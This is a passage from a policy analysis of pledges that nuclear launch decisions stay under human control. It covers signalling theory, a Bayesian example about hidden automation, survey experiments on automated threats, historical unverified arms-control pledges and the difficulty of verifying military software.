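One argument for going ahead without every nuclear-armed state is that the P5 own about 95 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. A promise between any two of them would still hold if North Korea refused to make one. A small group can also agree on more precise wording, since wider membership tends to dilute a text, as the 2026 NPT conference showed. States left out at first can still adopt a good sentence later, as Pakistan did with the Western wording of 2022.

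However, a state's share of warheads is a poor measure of the danger it poses. A P5 text would leave out India and Pakistan, rivals with some of the shortest missile flight times, and North Korea, the only state whose law provides for an automatic nuclear strike. It might also make later agreement harder if the five appeared to be certifying their own good conduct. Equatorial Guinea objected to another UN resolution in 2025 because it implied a distinction between legitimate and illegitimate nuclear-armed states, and other states may well share that objection. The states left out may then demand recognition as a condition of joining. A promise by five governments could also be misreported as a promise by "the nuclear powers", which would ease the pressure on the other four.

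The objection about reciprocity is weaker here than in ordinary arms control, where a state that limits its missiles while a neighbour builds more may lose a war. Keeping a person in charge of launch orders mostly protects a government from its own errors, whatever its neighbour does. The exception is a strict text that rules out launch on warning, since a state with vulnerable silos could lose missiles by waiting. China might reasonably want to know India's and America's positions before signing such a text.

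A partial declaration is therefore better than none if it includes both sides of at least one rivalry. The 2022 working paper did not, because its three signatories are allies who have little fear of one another's missiles. Russia and China learned about Western policy from it but offered nothing in return. A text signed only by the United States and China, or only by India and Pakistan, would do more, even with fewer signatures. A partial declaration should list its signatories, avoid claiming to represent "all nuclear-armed states", and remain in force whether or not anyone else signs.

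## Estimating how far a declaration makes a state more predictable

A declaration between two rivals reduces the danger only if it changes what each expects the other to do in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, lists ways people think AI could upset relations between nuclear powers. They include machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled war and the loss of "firebreaks", the points at which a person can stop an escalation. A promise of human control affects some of these dangers much more than others.

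### How a rival behaves if it expects automatic launch

A state that expects its adversary's weapons to launch automatically has to worry about anything that might look like an attack to the adversary's sensors, including its own missile tests. A credible promise of human control would ease this fear, because a software fault would also have to mislead a person before it caused a launch. Some fear would remain, because software can mislead the people in charge. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selective data that tended to confirm existing suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

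A rival that expects automatic launch can also become more careful. It may keep its aircraft further from a border, or back down, because it cannot count on anyone to recognise a mistake. The state with the automated weapons benefits from that caution, and would lose some of that benefit if it credibly promised human control.

Early attacks on command systems are the hardest case. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack an opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Military planners have considered such operations for decades. Christopher Ford, who ran arms control policy at the US State Department in 2020, recounts that in 1982–83 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit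 to explore jamming Soviet military communications and inserting false signals into them. Ford thinks AI could make such attacks easier (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026).

A promise of human control could make a rival either less or more inclined to attack a state's nuclear command. A rival that believes the promise has less reason to hack a launch computer, but it may see more to gain from killing the leaders or cutting their communications, because no machine would retaliate in their place. The promise also doesn't address the danger that worries Ford most, which is that AI built to win a conventional war might choose targets that serve both conventional and nuclear command. The victim could then conclude that a nuclear attack had begun.

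A credible promise would therefore do most to reduce the fear of an automatic launch after a false alarm. Economists and political scientists have used signalling theory to study how credible a promise can be.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the original model, in which an informed sender gives a possibly vague message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn from the message.

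*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, to show when a claim can be believed. If she would enjoy a demanding job only if she were good at it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

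A government that keeps humans in control benefits when its rival knows this. A government with a secret automatic launcher would probably also want its rival to believe that humans are in control, since that would spare it protests, sanctions and attempts to hack the system. Both governments would make the same promise, so the rival can learn little from it about which kind of government it faces.

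A declaration can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin observe that people normally start from a statement's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the model in Trager (2010), *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can arm, seek allies or strike first, as well as choose whether to back down. An adversary's statements can then change what the threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions, even when making them carries no direct penalty.

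A costly signal is more convincing because a dishonest sender would lose too much by copying it. Farrell and Rabin credit the idea to the economist Michael Spence, whose best-known example is that a degree can show ability if less able people would find it too hard to earn. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such signals. They can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that they would be punished at home for breaking.

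A declaration of human control only weakly constrains a government, because a breach would be so hard to detect. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether a signal penalizes them later for backing down or requires a sacrifice up front, but he acknowledges that this logic does not always hold in practice.

Most of this theory is about threats, while a promise of human control is meant to reassure. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Letting a rival's officers watch a launch exercise might be such a signal. It could expose weaknesses in any command system, but a government hiding an automatic launcher would have more to lose.

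### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows that a promise that is easy to make should do little to reassure a rival. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

A rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has hidden automation, meaning a system that would launch without a new human order. It believes that an automated state would issue the declaration with probability 0.8, and a non-automated state with probability 0.95. Once the state issues the declaration, the probability of hidden automation is

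(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6 per cent.

The rival then obtains independent evidence, perhaps an intercepted drill in which officers had to approve every launch. It would have had a 0.3 chance of seeing this from an automated state and a 0.9 chance from a non-automated one. The calculation becomes

(0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.024 / 0.7935 ≈ 3.0 per cent.

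The same assumptions give the other results in the table.

| What the rival learns | Probability of hidden automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The state issues the declaration | 8.6% |
| The state issues the declaration, and the evidence appears | 3.0% |
| The evidence appears, and the rival knows nothing about a declaration | 3.6% |
| The state declines to issue the declaration | 31% |
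| The state issues the declaration, but the rival looks for the evidence and does not find it | 40% |

Most of the reassurance comes from the evidence. A missing declaration changes the estimate more than an issued one does, because in this example few states without automation would decline to issue one. Real refusals are harder to interpret because they can have other causes. Israel's silence, for example, follows from its policy of opacity.

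Drafters can make a declaration more informative by making it harder for a dishonest government to sign. If only 40 per cent of automated states but 90 per cent of the others would sign a detailed declaration, a signature alone would lower the probability that a state is automated from 10 to 4.7 per cent.

The calculation for the intercepted drill also depends on the drill being independent of the declaration. If the government staged the drill for foreign eavesdroppers, it only repeats the declaration in another form.

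People also revise their beliefs less neatly than the formula predicts. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. On the numbers above, an official who thinks hidden automation is 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate to 46 per cent after the declaration and 22 per cent after the evidence. If officials resemble the survey participants, many of the most suspicious will lower their estimates by less.

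### Is the promise too easy?

Ford calls the affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit". He thinks the decision to use nuclear weapons is the one leaders would be least willing to give to a computer.

An automatic launcher faces practical obstacles besides the shortage of training data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs. If a rival accepts this reasoning and starts with an estimate of 1 per cent, the declaration in the worked example lowers that estimate to about 0.8 per cent, which is too small a change to affect anyone's plans.

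Ford allows some exceptions. He counts Perimeter as an automatic launcher, which Podvig disputes, and he would not rule out North Korea. He also sees some logic in full autonomy once an all-out nuclear war has begun and a state is trying to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they can be fired. He compares this to a warship's defensive gun, which crews can switch to automatic when missiles approach. Ford concedes that such a plan would contradict the Biden–Xi affirmation. A rival could not rule out the plan from the affirmation alone, although by then the affirmation would have failed to prevent the war.

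In his main argument, Ford treats the declaration as information about what today's leaders intend. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes signalling from commitment as ways institutions can influence states. A promise that reveals nothing new about present leaders may still constrain later ones. A future president with better software and less warning time might find automation more attractive than Ford expects. To automate, that president would have to withdraw the declaration, reinterpret it or break it in secret. A law such as section 1638 of the US defence act adds another obstacle, because Congress would have to change it.

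A declaration can also guide procurement. An officer who writes the specification for a new command system could turn the promise into a requirement, for example that the software cannot transmit a launch order until two people have approved it. This matters because contractors and engineers can add automation feature by feature, without a single major decision by a leader. Ford describes how human judgement might also erode without any formal transfer of authority. He cites press reports that operators of Project Maven, a Pentagon system for identifying targets, approved the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession, though he says he cannot judge whether the concern is justified. A promise that covers only the final decision would do little to prevent this erosion.

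Finally, officials can use the declaration to object to a design. An engineer who thinks the design removes a necessary human check can cite government policy instead of having to win an argument about nuclear strategy. These disputes are usually secret, so it is hard to know how often a declaration would settle one.

### The experiment on automated threats

A long-standing argument in strategic theory suggests that some leaders might gain a great deal by giving up the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Ford assumes they would gain little. As Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more believable by limiting their own freedom to back down. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out invites destruction. A computer would carry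 it out anyway, unless its programmers programmed it to weigh the consequences. The usual comparison is with a game of chicken, in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car so that the other has to swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, they also read that the system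 was switched on.

Participants in the first study read an explicit statement that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed that statement from the later two studies, which made the contrast between the two versions less stark. Each member of the public saw one randomly chosen version, while members of parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one.

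| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
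| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, but it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine, or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was automated.

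These results show that automation might give a state some leverage, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Participants answered questions about a single imaginary scenario, without advisers, secret intelligence or responsibility for the outcome. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision. The MP sample was small, and the effects on credibility and on willingness to back down did not consistently appear together across the studies. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the changes "meaningful but modest".

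### The case for ambiguity

If automation frightens rivals, a state that leaves them unsure whether it has automated its launch procedure could gain some leverage without accepting the risk of an accident. This would appeal most to a state that has weak conventional forces or fears an attack on its leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a policy to Washington's deliberate vagueness about defending Taiwan. They also argue in their August 2026 article that automation can influence a rival who isn't certain it exists, so states may bluff about having it.

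Their experiment does not establish this, because participants were told as a fact that the automated system existed and was on. It therefore measured the effect of certainty, not doubt. If the effect were proportional to the rival's belief that the system is on, a 10 per cent suspicion would reduce the nine-point change among MPs to about one point. Fear may not be proportional to belief in this way, but the study cannot show whether it is.

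The 2025 version of the paper reports an "ambiguous" condition, but it does not test the claim, because the ambiguity was about whether Putin would use nuclear weapons at all. In this condition, he warned NATO not to intervene and mentioned that Russian sensors could detect an intervention, but did not explicitly threaten nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz found this vague warning the least effective of the three. In the first public sample, 35 per cent of participants thought Russian nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. MPs put the chance at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one.

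However, explicit threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague warning did. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these reactions, perhaps because participants were already alarmed. A real rival that suspected automation might also try to hack the system or speed up its own launch procedures, which the survey could not measure.

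The reason a state automates also affects how informative its declaration is. A state that built an automatic launcher to frighten its rivals would want them to know about it and would be reluctant to promise human control, while a state that built one as secret insurance would sign readily. The figure of 0.8 in the worked example combines these two motives, and a rival that knew which one applied should use a very different number. Some states with full human control might also refuse to sign to keep their rivals uncertain, which makes refusal weaker evidence of automation than the example suggests.

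Preserving ambiguity is a poor reason for most nuclear-armed states to refuse a declaration. A government can promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons while staying vague about what would lead that person to use them, as the United States already does. States whose forces could survive a first strike have little need for extra doubt about whether a person would make the decision. North Korea, which fears a decapitation strike, has a stronger reason to preserve that doubt.

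## What earlier unverified pledges achieved

The worked example used invented probabilities, but governments have made real promises about weapons without providing for inspections. Seven of these promises give some idea of what a promise of human control might be worth.

### The 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would "detarget" their strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) devotes two sentences to this pledge and includes no way to verify it. It is the closest precedent for a promise about AI, because both presidents had agreed to change a computer setting.

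The United States pointed its 500 older Minuteman III missiles at the ocean and removed all targeting information from its newer ones, according to a Pentagon statement collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. Russia put its missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan". The command specialist Bruce Blair told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that the Russian missiles still had their wartime targets in memory. By his account, Russia could re-aim all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds with a single order over a computer network, and the United States could re-aim its own just as quickly.

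Supporters argued that an accidentally launched missile would at least miss its old target. Blair agreed that an American missile would land in the ocean, but said that a Russian one would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target. If he was right, a Russian missile launched by accident could still hit that target even if Russia had kept its promise.

Nobody outside Russia could confirm that it had changed the setting. The journalist Pavel Felgenhauer reported in The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* that the Russian military said its readiness had not suffered. In January 1995, almost eight months after the deadline for detargeting, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off Norway. Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his advisers for several minutes before officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was a scientific probe,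 and Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) describes this as the first time a Russian leader had activated the briefcase in an emergency. Russian officers evidently did not treat the agreement as a reason to rule out an American attack.

Politicians claimed more for the agreement than it could support. In a House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the Republican Curt Weldon said Clinton had told audiences 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened them, although the Pentagon had already reported that it could not verify this. His Democratic opponent, Ron Dellums, agreed on the substance and objected only to making the president certify something that nobody could know.

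In May 1997 Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to detargeting, as the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) recounts. Removing the warheads would have been a stronger pledge than detargeting. Blair and colleagues estimated that putting warheads back would take weeks and that satellites could see their removal. They also suggested pinning open the switches that let a missile's engines ignite, so that maintenance crews would have to enter each silo before a launch. This would guarantee human involvement regardless of any software's output, but it would also rule out launch on warning.

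Drafters can learn from this case to specify what a system does when something goes wrong. A promise that software will not launch a weapon should also cover what happens if the software loses contact with headquarters, restarts or receives a corrupted order. Otherwise a government could keep the promise in normal operation while the software's fallback setting was to launch.

### The tactical weapons withdrawals of 1991

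The next pledges had more substance because they involved physical changes to nuclear forces. In September 1991, with the Soviet Union breaking up, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. He also promised to remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later President Gorbachev made similar promises, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the American and Russian pledges as politically binding commitments that nobody could verify.

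The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* records that the United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and destroyed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia, even though the Soviet Union dissolved within days of their promise to do so. A treaty with the same results would probably have taken years to negotiate.

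The disputes concern what happened to the Russian weapons in storage. In 2007 a Russian general said his country had cut the air force's tactical weapons by 50 per cent, those of the missile defence troops by 60 per cent and those on submarines by 30 per cent. But outside estimates of the original Soviet total ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so outsiders could not work out from these percentages how many weapons were left. The promises were also made in presidential speeches, and neither side defined their terms precisely. The US State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had not disclosed whether it had eliminated several types of warhead. American officials left the complaint out of their 2017 compliance report but later concluded, mainly from intelligence, that Russia no longer felt bound to give up all the warheads for its ground forces.

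Both governments had reasons to act whatever the other did. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, one of Moscow's main concerns was control of the warheads in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Washington worried about the same weapons. The pledges were also easier to reverse than they looked. Bush promised to keep tactical weapons off ships only in "normal circumstances", and the United States kept some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage until it decided in 2010 to retire them. Russia told other governments in 2005 that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory, but it has since placed nuclear weapons in Belarus.

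Outsiders could be more confident about the withdrawals than about the destruction, because thousands of weapons left foreign bases and ships. They could also be more confident in a promise about software if it came with a similar physical step. For example, Russia could retire the command missiles that its backup launch system, Perimeter, uses to transmit launch orders. The percentages also show why a pledge needs a baseline. If a government promises to add no further automation, its rivals learn little unless they know how much it already has.

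### Pledges about the use of nuclear weapons

A state breaks a no-first-use pledge only by starting a nuclear war, so in peacetime its rivals have to judge the pledge by the state's plans, exercises and forces. The Soviet Union made such a pledge in 1982 and maintained it while it expected to win a conventional war. Russia abandoned the pledge in a draft military doctrine in May 1992 and confirmed the change in November 1993, according to Blair, as its conventional army decayed and it came to rely more on nuclear weapons.

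American analysts did not expect Moscow to use nuclear weapons lightly. In a paper that the National Security Archive (2025) published with records of the 1983 war scare, the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use either to pre-empt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to prevent a general defeat. Soviet military theorists took only the first reason seriously, because they thought they could win without nuclear weapons. The analysts based these conclusions on Soviet military writing and the balance of forces.

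Pre-emption was also the weak point of the pledge. A Soviet planner convinced that NATO was about to fire could have regarded a Soviet strike as a response, while NATO would have called it first use. The National Security Archive (2005) reported that documents from former Warsaw Pact archives describe a long-standing strategy that included using nuclear weapons first, apparently to pre-empt NATO. However, a 1964 war plan described in the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* assumes that NATO strikes first. That plan also predates the pledge by 18 years, so it cannot show that the Soviet Union intended to break the pledge.

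Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so a surprise attack would have required preparations that others might have noticed. Storing them separately probably did more to persuade outsiders than the pledge did. But American officials have questioned whether the pledge would hold if a conventional attack threatened China's nuclear forces. China's military archives are largely closed, so historians cannot compare the pledge with war plans as they have begun to do for the Warsaw Pact. The pledge is also becoming harder to judge as China's forces grow and perhaps move towards launch on warning.

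A promise of human control has the same weakness, because the clearest proof of a breach would be a launch that no person had ordered. Each side can also interpret the word "decision" differently, and a state could apply it to switching on an automatic system. The word "first" in no-first-use pledges left similar room, since a planner could count a pre-emptive strike as a response.

In January 2022 the P5 leaders jointly stated that a nuclear war must never be fought, which was even vaguer. They also repeated that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state, a claim as hard to check as it had been in 1994. On 24 February President Putin sent his army into Ukraine and warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto special alert.

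Russia did not violate the statement's wording, because it has not fought a nuclear war. The five leaders had also written that nuclear weapons should deter aggression and prevent war, and Moscow could claim that its threats served those purposes. But anyone who took the statement as a sign of Russian restraint would have been wrong within two months. The statement expressed a shared belief about nuclear war but did not require any government to change how it behaved in a crisis.

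In February 2026 a group of former officials, officers and scholars from several nuclear-armed states still called the statement important in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). They asked the P5 to reinforce it by endorsing "fail-safe" reviews, in which each state examines its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. The P5 did not do so at that spring's NPT conference. One practical advantage of the proposal is that a government that finds a fault in its own warning software is safer even if its rivals never learn about the review.

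### The moratorium on anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite in orbit. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that no international legal framework prohibited such tests. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties" in posts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

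That description was accurate because the tests leave evidence in orbit. States had carried out 16 tests since 1968, producing more than 6,300 pieces of debris. China's 2007 test created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Several countries and companies track the debris, so no government could hide a breach or control the evidence of one.

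The United States also gave up little by making the promise. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that further tests would bring little advantage. The promise allows a state to keep the missiles and to test them without hitting a satellite.

By early 2025, 37 other countries had made the same commitment. But the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) notes that only China, India, the United States and Russia (including the Soviet Union) had destroyed a satellite in such a test. When the UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reported. The moratorium has therefore restrained at most one state that had conducted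 such tests, the United States.

No state is known to have carried out another destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after the American promise. Russia, China and India did not join the moratorium, so little of their restraint can be attributed to it. Its main value would come after a breach, when other governments could prove what had happened and who had done it.

The American pledge covered the one part of anti-satellite warfare that everyone can see. Little about nuclear software is visible in that way. A promise to keep a crew on duty at every launch site would be easier to check than one about what a program may do, but it would not cover early warning or the advice given to a leader.

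### A binding treaty that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only one of the seven pledges with full legal force. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they had, but they did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union became a party in 1975 and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, and Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the biological weapons programme existed, about 17 years after the Soviet Union joined the convention. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025)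 concludes that Russia absorbed the programme, never dismantled it and still maintains it. Russia denies this. The American conclusion rests partly on secret intelligence, but some of the evidence is public, such as the renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weaponising viruses.

A second Soviet violation from the same period ended differently. American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) covers both cases in a review of American findings since 1984. The same government broke both treaties, and both were binding, but the biggest difference was that anyone with a satellite could photograph the radar.

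The convention also shows how hard it is to police a technology with legitimate uses. It prohibits biological agents that have no protective or peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its staff intend. The U.S. State Department says it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work that the convention would forbid. Inspectors of military software would have a similar problem. A program that recommends a target and one that attacks it may share nearly all their code, and a change of permissions could turn the first into the second.

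### Legal force and verification

Whether a promise is legally binding and whether others can check it are separate questions. The U.S. State Department assesses other countries' "compliance" with binding agreements and their "adherence" to political commitments. It uses much the same evidence for both, including intelligence, inspections where they exist, public sources and whatever the other government tells it. A commitment's legal status affects what the injured state may do about a breach but does not help it discover one.

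A political commitment can also come with inspections. The Vienna Document is not legally binding, but under it European and Central Asian states exchange military data and receive inspectors. Compliance has been mixed, but other states can see who is failing to comply. The Kyrgyz Republic has not supplied its annual data since 2014. In 2022 Belarus did not properly notify other states of the Russian forces gathering on its territory to attack Ukraine, and its Baltic neighbours used the document's procedures to ask about troops near the border. The questions did not stop the invasion, but they showed Belarus that other states had noticed the troops.

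Even a binding treaty with inspections may not survive. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped declaring its numbers of deployed warheads and launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The United States at least knew at once that it had lost this information, whereas it had no such warning about the Soviet biological programme. If the drafter of a promise about nuclear software can get either legal force or a means of checking, but not both, they should usually choose the means of checking.

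### Which features went with compliance

| Pledge | Legally binding? | Could others see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Did rivals reciprocate? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting, 1994 | No | No | Almost none | Yes | Probably kept, but reversible in seconds |
| Tactical weapons withdrawals, 1991–92 | No | Withdrawal partly, destruction barely | Moderate, with benefits for each side's own safety | Yes | Large withdrawals; Russian destruction disputed |
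| No first use, Soviet Union, 1982 | No | Only in a war | Low until conventional forces declined | NATO did not | Never tested; Russia withdrew it openly |
| No first use, China, since 1964 | No | Only in a war, though storage of warheads gives clues | Low, but rising if China wants faster launch | Mostly not | Never tested; still in force |
| P5 statement on nuclear war, 2022 | No | Only in a war | None | Yes, in a joint text | Letter kept; Russian threats within two months |
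| Anti-satellite test moratorium, 2022 | No | Yes, from debris | Low | Not by Russia, China or India | No known breach by early 2025 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Rarely | High for a state that wanted the weapons | Formally | Soviet Union secretly broke it |

These cases are few and were chosen because they are well known and resemble a promise of human control in some way, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of compliance. They also make promises that are hard to check look more successful, because an undiscovered breach looks the same as compliance.

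Observability is the best-supported explanation for compliance, since it made a difference even when the government stayed the same. Russia's withdrawals are better established than its destruction of warheads, and the Soviet Union gave up its radar but hid its laboratories. Governments also tended to keep pledges that meant giving up little, although a government may keep such a pledge because it never wanted to do the forbidden thing. The Soviet no-first-use pledge suggests that these pledges last only while keeping them requires little sacrifice.

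The evidence for reciprocity is weaker. Gorbachev's quick reply to Bush helped the 1991 withdrawals, but both leaders already wanted tighter control of the weapons. Every party to the Biological Weapons Convention made the same promise, but this did not restrain the Soviet Union, perhaps because no party could see whether the others were keeping it.

These cases offer almost no evidence that domestic law helps states keep their pledges, mainly because it played little part in them. In Russia it may even have worked against compliance. Yeltsin issued a decree on the biological programme in 1992, but the U.S. State Department reports that the work continued and that Russian legislation makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. A law such as section 1638 of the American defence act may work better where legislators can question officials and where employees can report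 a breach without going to prison.

For most nuclear-armed states, a promise of human control is like detargeting: easy to keep and hard for others to observe. Judging by earlier pledges, such a promise will probably hold for as long as leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. If a leader changed their mind, rivals might not find out for years.

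## Checking compliance from outside

Governments can check on one another without permission by using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as "national technical means". This has worked well for missiles. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes that the SALT agreements and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the 1970s relied on each side's own intelligence. Outside checks have also worked for nuclear tests. About 300 sensor stations now monitor for nuclear explosions, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the network's record.

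Missiles and explosions leave physical traces. China could not hide the construction of three large silo fields in its north, and by January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into them, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. But satellites cannot detect how many warheads a missile carries, so the first SALT agreement instead limited launchers, which could be counted.

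### Why software is harder to check than silos

Suppose a warning program shows its conclusion to an officer, who decides whether to pass it on. An engineer could change a setting so that the conclusion goes straight to the launch crews. The computers, the building and the electricity bill would stay the same, and the officer might still be at the desk. The engineer could also restore the human check before an exercise and remove it afterwards. A satellite photograph of a silo stays accurate for some time because a silo takes far longer to build or destroy, but evidence that a program needed human approval in June is little help in judging whether it still did in July.

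*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that checks made without cooperation are of limited use, because states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of one another's computing. Satellites can spot a large data centre or its power supply, but a data centre mainly indicates that a state can train large models. A finished warning model might run on a few servers inside an existing command post. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they do not give off radiation.

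Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They assume that the inspected state may cooperate, so outside methods alone should do worse.

Verifying human control would also take more than finding out whether a command system contains AI. CSET's *AI Verification*, which concentrates on machines such as military drones, distinguishes between whether a system contains AI and which functions that AI can command. A promise of human control depends mostly on the second, and CSET found that few people had proposed practical ways to check such things.

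### What a rival can look for

As in the worked example on hidden automation, a sign is useful only if it would probably look different in a state that was breaking its promise. Many signs fail this test because software that advises an officer requires much the same research, contracts and computers as software that replaces one.

Published doctrine and law would usually look the same whether or not a state had automated its launch orders, since a government that did so secretly would have no reason to announce it. The exception is a state that wants others to know, as North Korea did with its 2022 law on automatic retaliation. Doctrine can still identify who is supposed to decide. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2003 Indian government statement that makes a council chaired by the prime minister "the sole body which can authorize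 the use of nuclear weapons". The statement also mentions alternative chains of command for retaliation, which an outsider could mistake for automation, although they probably consist of human successors.

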